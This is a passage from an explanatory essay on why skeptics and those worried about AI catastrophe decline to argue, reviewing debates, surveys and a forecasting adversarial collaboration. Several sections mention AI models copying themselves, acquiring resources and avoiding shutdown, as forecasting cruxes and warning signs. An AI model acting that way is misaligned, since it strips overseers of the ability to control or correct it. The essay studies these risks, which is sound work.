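Doctorow's own objection to the wager is "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants another $2–3 trillion, and Elon Musk wants to surround the sun with solar collectors to power more of it. If that fails too, someone can always propose a bigger project. This is a good question for investors, but Bengio was arguing for precautions, which don't require anyone to build a godlike AI. The equivalent question for Bengio is what would show that the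 precautions are no longer necessary.

### Distraction from present harms

The 2023 letter asking for a six-month AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from people and companies deploying automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Margaret Mitchell, one of the group, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their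 research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The journal Nature agreed that summer in an editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* examines the editorial and quotes its conclusion that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive".

Some people refuse to argue about AI catastrophe because they think talking about it takes attention away from present harms. Testing this reason requires evidence on whether the talk really has that effect, rather than on whether AI could kill everyone. A person might give AI a 5% chance of killing everyone and still think that talking about it does more harm than good.

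Swoboda and colleagues restate the complaint as a formal argument. It claims that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward future dangers.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If it does these things, the argument goes, it distracts people from present harms.

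They find little evidence for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy discussions of many industries, and in tobacco and energy they have usually played down the risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. A company that wanted everyone to think about the distant future wouldn't do that. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

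Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Parts of the paper's reply are thin. Newsom's veto shows that people worried about catastrophe were defeated in California, but not how many other bills the legislature might have passed with the time it spent on that one. The paper's stronger point is that people can pay attention to one danger without neglecting another, and a rule that makes companies test their models may help with both. The paper also acknowledges some real trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data might do a lot for fairness and nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

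In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect ordinary readers, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

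The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, all groups, including the people who had just read the catastrophe headlines, thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

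One result from the second experiment did favor the distraction argument. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. So the drop was probably a fluke, though a small effect is still possible.

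*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but objects to Hoes using the phrase "sci-fi doom" to announce it. Its author adds that someone who talks like that was, if anything, biased toward the opposite result, which makes the finding a bit more believable. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that the public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

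But the experiment measured the worries of people who had spent a few minutes reading headlines, while Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots coauthors were mostly criticizing regulators and the people who set their agenda. Readers can worry about two things at once, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. The distraction argument has failed for public opinion, but it remains open for legislation and research money because no similar experiment has been done on a parliament.

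Talk of extinction may not be a very effective distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilization, but that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe have a selfish reason to talk about present harms too.

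### "A cynical marketing ploy"

Doctorow doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. He calls worrying about what happens if it becomes intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". A company that warns its product might take over the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful.

The best reply to the marketing theory is that warning of catastrophe would be a strange way to sell AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a company that deliberately frightened politicians would probably get more regulation, not less. In 2024 whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have let them talk. Still, an executive can enjoy sounding powerful in public while lobbying against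 regulation in private, so the reply weakens the marketing theory but doesn't refute it.

The theory also fits Bengio badly. He runs LawZero, an initiative that aims to create an international consortium to build open, auditable and safe AI as a public good. Doctorow noticed this, so the essay in Pluralistic ends with an offer. Doctorow already fears corporations, which he describes as artificial lifeforms that have escaped human control, corrupted public knowledge and captured governments. Fighting them would take free, auditable software that no company or foreign government can switch off, which sounds a lot like what Bengio wants to build. Doctorow proposes that they build it together, and promises to help fight the "evil god" next if it still looms after they beat the corporations.

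This is much better than a plain refusal, because Doctorow says what he'll do if he turns out to be wrong. But he offers to help only after some of the richest companies in history have been defeated. Bengio thinks the danger may be close, and if he's right, Doctorow's help will come too late.

People in AI safety have answered Doctorow. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* reviews his 2026 book about AI and challenges its cynicism about the safety movement. The reviewer, a longtime fan who had just taken a course on AI safety, disclosed that an AI model had drafted the section arguing that the risk isn't invented.

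Other skeptics explain the fear by psychology or faith. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the prophecies so similar to older ones that they deserve more attention from people who study "repressed ancient anxieties" than from policymakers. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* complains that believers move the date when a prediction fails, and points out that the *AI 2027* team now expects things to take longer than it once did. The complaint about dates is worth checking, and checking it doesn't require deciding whether anyone is religious. The resemblance to old prophecies is weaker evidence, because people also told stories for thousands of years about plagues and floods, which did happen.

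### Answering takes longer than asserting

Suppose it takes one minute to make a claim about AI and twenty minutes to check it and write a fair reply. Someone who makes claims for an hour then creates twenty hours of work for anyone who wants to answer them all, whether or not the claims are good.

The Mechanize founders write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they want to engage with their critics but that there is "no standard argument to respond to", because no single text speaks for everyone in AI safety. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had already anticipated their demand for empirical evidence in the Sequences, a very long series of essays about reasoning, and linked to a page on "logical rudeness". That may be true, but the reply also illustrates the founders' complaint, since they had answered a whole book and were told they should have answered something else.

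Some skeptics limit the time they spend arguing by banning debate altogether. SneerClub is a forum for making fun of LessWrong and its neighbors. When a member started a thread called *Love the sneer but I still take AI risks v seriously*, another reasonably asked whether that meant the arrest of dissidents whom AI had identified, or a data center that becomes a magical superintelligence in a few hours and deletes all life on earth. A moderator then locked the thread as an example of "why sneerclub is not debate club". A forum can set whatever rules it likes, and one that allowed this debate would soon have time for nothing else. But if members see no good counterarguments on their own forum, they shouldn't conclude that none exist.

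Answering arguments takes time, which is a good reason to answer one instead of fifty. The Mechanize founders replied to the main chapter of the best-known book, so people who disagree with them now have something specific to attack. Writing an answer once and linking to it also saves a lot of time, though the person who receives the link still has to read it. Sites like AISafety.info exist for this reason.

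### Talking past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor chose to set out a rival worldview instead of rebutting the case for superintelligence point by point. One reason to do this is that people with different ideas of what intelligence is or how technology spreads can argue about a piece of news without ever addressing those differences.

At the Munk Debate of June 2023, probably the best-known public debate on the subject, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, compared the four positions and found that Bengio and Tegmark agreed about nearly everything, while their opponents disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superintelligence was coming and that people would make it docile. Mitchell thought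 AI would remain below human level for a long time. Bengio and Tegmark therefore needed a different argument against each of them.

Mitchell also said that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. The usual answer is that it would understand them but might not care, and one of von Wendt's readers complained that neither Bengio nor Tegmark gave this answer. Mitchell also objected that talk of extinction was taking up all the attention. Nobody asked which policies against extinction would interfere with policies against present harms. A specific answer would have been more useful than further argument about whether the danger is real.

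Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* about the Munk debate on AI, thinks such debates are generally terrible for conveying anything of substance. That is a reason to avoid the format, but it doesn't show that people with the two worldviews can't engage with each other's arguments. Within days, Byrnes and some readers had identified in writing where the two sides talked past each other.

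### When the concerned won't argue

People who worry about AI catastrophe also refuse to argue, though they less often call it refusing. Some just post a cartoon of the dog in the burning room, and others tell the critic to go away and read.

Under Byrnes's post, one reader wrote that Mitchell was either uninformed or unwilling to engage, and that "she just needs to listen to" one of Yampolskiy's podcast interviews. The reader also suspected that scientists like her were defensive and felt threatened by regulation. Byrnes answered that Mitchell definitely knew the arguments, since she had written about them in a magazine and discussed them with Byrnes on Twitter. Mitchell had heard the case for catastrophe and thought it was wrong, a possibility the reader's two explanations left out.

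Von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased and says he would have been among the 8% of the debate audience who weren't prepared to change their minds. He writes that LeCun and Mitchell don't seem very familiar with standard ideas in AI safety, and wonders whether LeCun's optimism is sincere or comes with his job at Meta. One commenter who watched the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, but still moved toward Bengio's view and toward the view that LessWrong is an echo chamber.

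Readers who are short of time sometimes skim an argument and reply anyway, which is a milder form of dismissal. A reader commenting on SE Gyges's essay against AI doom apologized for having only browsed it, then asked Gyges to summarize why replacing humanity as the most capable "lifeform" on Earth was a good idea, but the essay's argument was that doom isn't inevitable. Another reader identified the disagreement, replying that most people who fear doom would agree that it isn't inevitable and still think it likely. The reader compared Gyges's argument to showing that someone could build a large bridge on the first try, when the worry was about teams racing to build one without enough time or money.

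Telling critics to read more is sometimes fair, because some of the unworried experts in Field's survey may have missed something. But the advice is useful only if it includes a specific argument and the objection that argument answers. Otherwise critics can do the reading and still be told they read the wrong thing. Skeptics who tell concerned people to learn how language models work should be just as specific.

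### What happens when nobody answers

Some people refuse to debate because they think taking part gives the other side credibility. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported six experiments on how an audience is affected when experts stay away. Their 1,773 participants heard or read a discussion in which somebody denied well-established science. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Either nobody replied to the denier, or an advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical trick, or did both. The researchers measured participants' attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion.

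The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Audiences with and without an advocate differed by about half a standard deviation, both in attitudes and in intentions to get vaccinated or act on climate change, so the typical person who heard an advocate scored higher than roughly 70% of those who heard only the denier. Giving the facts and exposing the denier's trick each helped, but doing both helped no more than doing one. Replying didn't backfire, even with audiences who already distrusted vaccines. But it usually didn't repair all of the damage, so Schmid and Betsch say experts should refuse only when refusing would cancel the event.

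Neither side of the AI debate can apply this to the other by casting itself as the scientists, though both would like to. Vaccines have safety records covering huge numbers of people, and researchers broadly agree about what the records show. AI researchers have no such agreement about catastrophe, and there are no records of superintelligence.

The advice about exposing tricks applies especially poorly to the AI debate. One trick in the experiments was to demand that a vaccine be 100% safe, which is unreasonable because no medical product is. Yampolskiy similarly wants guaranteed safety from superintelligence, but wanting something close to a guarantee might be reasonable if a single failure could kill everyone. The two sides disagree about whether it could, so a skeptic who accuses him of the same trick is assuming the answer. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after the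 discussion, and nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

An audience that hears only one side tends to move toward it. This more modest lesson probably does carry over to the debate over AI catastrophe, because it doesn't depend on who is right.

Kestin and Soares provide an example with AI. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. (The median went from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic, but the survey offered only seven ranges and the median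 moved up by one of them.)

Newcomers' estimates moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him. They had also chosen to attend a talk with that title. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if persuasion works best on people who haven't heard the replies. Kestin raised some replies as moderator, but nobody on stage was trying to win the argument for the skeptics. When skeptics stay away because they think these events are beneath them, newcomers hear mostly Soares's side.

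### The vote in Toronto

The skeptics did take part in the Munk Debate. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat and 33% disagreed. 92% said they might change their minds, which the moderator thought might be a record. After the debate, the vote was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing and lists LeCun and Mitchell's team as the winner, because the side that gains votes wins even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

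The result means very little. According to von Wendt, the voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organizing team knows how many people answered, and the first figures to appear were 61% and 39%. The side that starts with fewer votes also has an advantage under these rules, because it has more opponents to convert. If 9% of the people on each side changed their minds for no reason, the majority would lose about 6 points and gain about 3, which gives the official result of 64% to 36%.

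Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show that either. A net swing of 3 points could come from 3% of the audience switching in one direction, or from 14% switching one way and 11% the other. To find out how many people switched, the organizers would have needed to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

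Skeptics lost nothing by appearing, while the side concerned about AI catastrophe may have lost a few votes but kept almost two thirds of the audience. The debate therefore gives little support to the view that debating is dangerous, and none to the view that a two-hour debate can settle the question.

### When it is reasonable to decline

Nobody can investigate every alarming claim, and people are right to ignore most of them. They can throw away a letter about a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, because physicists have examined that kind of claim and know why it fails. People can also tentatively dismiss an unfamiliar claim if it resembles others that deserved dismissal, but they should reconsider if they learn something that sets it apart. For example, someone who first heard that COVID might have come from a laboratory could have taken it for one more conspiracy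 theory, but should have looked again on learning that Wuhan had a laboratory that studied such viruses.

A skeptic who is tired of arguing about AI catastrophe can decline to argue and still say what would make them look again, such as superforecasters putting the risk above 5%, or an AI outside any test copying itself to computers its owners don't control. A concerned person who is tired of skeptics can do the same, for example by naming several generations of more capable models that misbehave less and less in tests they don't recognize as tests. Saying this takes one sentence, and it shows that the person is still willing to think about the question. Doctorow nearly does this, and would only need to say what would count as a sign that the evil god is looming.

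Turning down a particular format is also reasonable. Pinker refused Alexander's public debate and wrote long essays instead, which gave readers more to examine than a debate would have. Refusing every format is harder to justify when there is an audience, because the other side will address it anyway.

People who refuse to argue should also be careful about what they conclude from refusing, because leaving an argument unanswered doesn't make it weaker. Nobody can justify being 99% sure that the case for catastrophe is wrong without having looked at it, or that it's right without having read the skeptics' replies.

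Finally, it matters who refuses to argue. A dentist with no interest in computers can ignore the dispute with a clear conscience, but the founders of an AI company can't, because if their critics are right, their company is helping to cause the disaster. The Mechanize founders wrote a reply even though they had plenty of excuses not to.

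## What happened when the two sides worked through their disagreement together?

In the spring of 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 who were skeptical spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. This was more demanding than a written reply, in which each side chooses which arguments to answer.

In an earlier attempt, a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suggested that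 many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough time to absorb them.

So the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what would settle their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published the results in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025. They considered four explanations for the disagreement:

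- The two sides haven't understood each other's arguments or spent enough time on them.
- They expect different things to happen by 2030.
- They expect different things to happen in the longer run.
- They have different worldviews, which affect their opinions on much more than AI.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned people

The skeptics had all taken part in the tournament and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the study's organizers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and also paid for this study.

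The funder therefore helped pick one of the teams. The researchers had a good reason to allow this, since critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could make a strong case for concern. But neither team is a random sample. The skeptics had also heard months of argument in 2022 without becoming worried, so the pool probably no longer included people who were easy to persuade. The study may make people look more stubborn than they usually are.

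The institute paid participants by the hour. The skeptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended sessions where they could question AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

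Both sides forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of living people wouldn't count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this focus confusing and possibly misleading, because they thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

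### Two months of talking

At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

The discussion probably caused little of the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and prominent AI scientists signed the statement on extinction just before it ended. Another participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which is also a bad outcome. Only one of the six cited something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

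The two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people might survive on a remote island. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median estimate was 32% and the skeptical group's was 1%.

The two sides also seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, participants named the best arguments on both sides, and their lists mostly matched. Both sides listed as good reasons for doubt that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for catastrophe rests on theory. The skeptics correctly named instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, and companies' incentives to be careless as reasons for concern. When presenting the concerned side's case, a skeptic with the alias Blake even complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

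The match wasn't perfect. Skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that one of the best reasons for concern was that people should be careful about extremely dangerous possibilities, even unlikely ones. That is close to the argument skeptics call Pascal's mugging, but concerned participants mostly relied on other arguments. A few participants also said that the other side had misunderstood them, and a person can list someone's arguments without seeing why that person finds them convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call their results "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, which seems about right.

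Such projects often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Those scholars could often test the disputed point with an experiment, which isn't possible for claims about the year 2100.

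### Do skeptics just need to read more?

Field's survey seems to point the other way, because the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey asked experts how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

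But the link between familiarity and concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Part of the correlation may also come from safety researchers alone, who made up about a tenth of the sample, learn these terms at work, and were much less likely than other experts to call the risks overstated.

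Field also tested whether reading would change experts' opinions. Each expert read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology by someone such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and their opinions barely changed either.

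The two studies are compatible if learning about the arguments matters mostly for people who are new to them. An expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence may reject the case for catastrophe for a bad reason, and could change their mind after hearing the argument. At Soares's Harvard talk, too, newcomers changed their views the most. But unfamiliarity can't explain why people who have read the arguments and can repeat them accurately still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

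### What is a crux worth?

If the two sides understood each other, they may still have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To find out, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best ones into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event, then the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happened.

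The researchers could then calculate what each person should believe if the event didn't happen. In the report's example, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a possible crux a 20% chance. If the crux happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%. The two future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to today's 25%. So if the crux doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8, or 29.7%.

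To compare cruxes, the researchers calculated each one's "value of information", meaning how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. This depends on how much the answer would change the person's view and how likely it is to do so. A crux has a low value of information if the answer that would change someone's mind is very unlikely.

The calculation starts with a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50%. In the example:

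- Today's estimate of 25% has an uncertainty of 0.562.
- If the crux happens, the estimate is 6.2% and the uncertainty is 0.232.
- If it doesn't happen, the estimate is 29.7% and the uncertainty is 0.608.
- The expected uncertainty afterward is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or 0.533.

Learning the answer therefore reduces the original uncertainty of 0.562 by about 0.029, or 5%. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. For at least half of the concerned participants, the best question on the list would remove about 5% or more of their uncertainty. For at least half of the skeptics, it would remove about 10% or more, but a skeptic who is already nearly certain has much less uncertainty to remove.

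This arithmetic limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because the average of their future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Anyone who is very confident, whether skeptical or concerned, must expect that almost nothing will make them much less confident. That expectation is compatible with being open-minded, but they need a good reason for being so confident in the first place.

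The results show that the two sides would learn little from the same events. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5%. Most of the skeptics wouldn't have changed their own estimates at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, there was no obvious reason to follow them later.

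Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more than conformity, since when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. But it is a poor way to settle a public dispute, because the superforecasters and alignment researchers also need evidence to change their minds, and none of them will if they are all waiting for their colleagues to go first.

Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10%. The answer will be easy to check, but it would not change the median participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group. Neither would learning whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030.

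### The best question they found

The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the real world. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to reduce their disagreement more than any other.

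The report works through the answers of a pair for whom its effect was typical.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael disagree by 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly reacts. If they don't, the gap shrinks to about 19 points. The researchers combined the pair's two forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point smaller than it is now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the expected reduction is 5.35% of their disagreement.

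So the answer to the most useful question in the study would close only about a twentieth of the gap, and mainly if nothing alarming happened. Blake reacts unusually little, though. The median skeptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators found these abilities, going from 0.1% to 1%, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%. Skeptics in general said they would respond more to demonstrations of danger than to theories about it, and this finding would be such a demonstration.

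Participants on the same side also disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some of the concerned would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem in time, while others would take it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming sooner. A skeptic pointed out that the abilities might be barely good enough to count, and that finding them would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. The wording may also cause problems when the result has to be judged. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong objected that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others and, for the most advanced models, would take a team of human engineers.

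The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The researchers didn't ask what participants would believe if several alarming things happened together, which might move skeptics more than any one of them would. They also gave participants only about ten minutes for most questions, so better cruxes may exist. But a large disagreement probably can't depend on a single event that both sides interpret the same way, because then they would only have to settle how likely that event was.

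Participants disagreed about how likely explosive economic growth was and about what it would mean. The median forecast among concerned participants was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% among skeptics. Every skeptic gave a lower forecast than every concerned participant. When the researchers asked whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely, ten participants said yes, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Rapid growth might show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people had learned to control it well enough to make money. People who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth should therefore also say what they think it would mean for the risk.

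### The next thousand years

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Nearly everyone expected powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%.

The two sides disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". Skeptics thought that a few important tasks might continue to need people for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much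 or because societies decided against it. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of at least one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
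| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as one of the study's most thought-provoking findings, because even some skeptics see a real chance of disaster over a thousand years. These skeptics clearly don't think AI is harmless. But the two groups agree less than the 30% and 40% figures suggest. The list includes misery caused by people misusing AI, which skeptics considered slightly more likely this century than the concerned group did, so two people could reach similar totals while fearing different things. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Timing also matters a great deal for policy, since a danger that arrives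 in 2600 leaves centuries to prepare.

Some skeptics nevertheless thought the risks they estimated were high enough to justify action. One considered a 1% risk high. Another said a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. If other skeptics agree, the two sides could support some of the same precautions without settling whose forecast is right.

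The study also found signs of a disagreement that goes beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that often followed humans' arrival on new continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which skeptics doubted were useful for predicting the future.

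This may explain why two months of discussion achieved so little. The concerned side mostly offered more theory, which the skeptics already distrusted, while the skeptics could point out that no catastrophe had happened so far, which the concerned side already knew. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as people wanting to keep agreeing with their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues say motivated reasoning is possible, and wonder whether personality matters, since the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines.

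### A search for something to disagree about

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop on the dispute between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor attended, along with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

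Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped rewrite until they were satisfied that it represented their views. It appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it depends on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans across virtually all tasks. The authors agreed on these predictions:

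- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually through the economy.
- If people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on nearly all the benchmarks in use in 2025.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as reliably booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
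- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

Several of these predictions are too cautious to be proven wrong, such as that AI "may" ace the benchmarks and "may" fail to book the flight. The authors were firmer about early 2029, when they expected the world to look basically as it did in 2025, with humans still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

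The *AI 2027* side agreed about 2029 "only barely". Its median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. When *AI 2027* came out seven months earlier, the dates had been 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two. If Kokotajlo had still thought strong AGI more likely than not by the end of 2028, the two sides would have disagreed about the near term. So the two sides agreed partly because the *AI 2027* side's timelines had lengthened.

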